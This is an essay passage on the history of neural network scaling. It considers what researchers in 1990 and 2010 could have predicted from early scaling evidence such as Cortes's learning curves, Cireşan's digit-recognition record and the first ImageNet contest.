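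By 1990, a researcher with an ordinary workstation could have plotted that curve by training networks of different sizes for between an hour and a month, a range of about 700-fold in compute, and measuring their error. Corinna Cortes and colleagues at Bell Laboratories did something similar in 1993, when they used the error of classifiers on small training sets to predict their performance on large ones. Such a curve could have justified using more computing power for networks that read handwriting, but it would have been a very unreliable basis for predicting AlexNet, which needed millions of times as much compute as NETtalk.

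In 2010 the evidence was much better. Two studies that Gwern cites, from 2001 and 2007, had found that fairly simple language programs keep improving as they get more text, and that the ranking of methods can change as the amount of text grows, though neither study was about neural networks. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland set a record for recognising handwritten digits with plain backpropagation, which they called "good old", by using more layers, more units, more training images and graphics cards. The first ImageNet contest, with more than a million labelled photographs, also took place that year. Someone who put these facts together could have given a large network a fair chance of winning the contest within a few years. They could not have told from digits and photographs whether the same approach would ever learn to reason, and the first scaling curves for transformers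 did not appear for another ten years.
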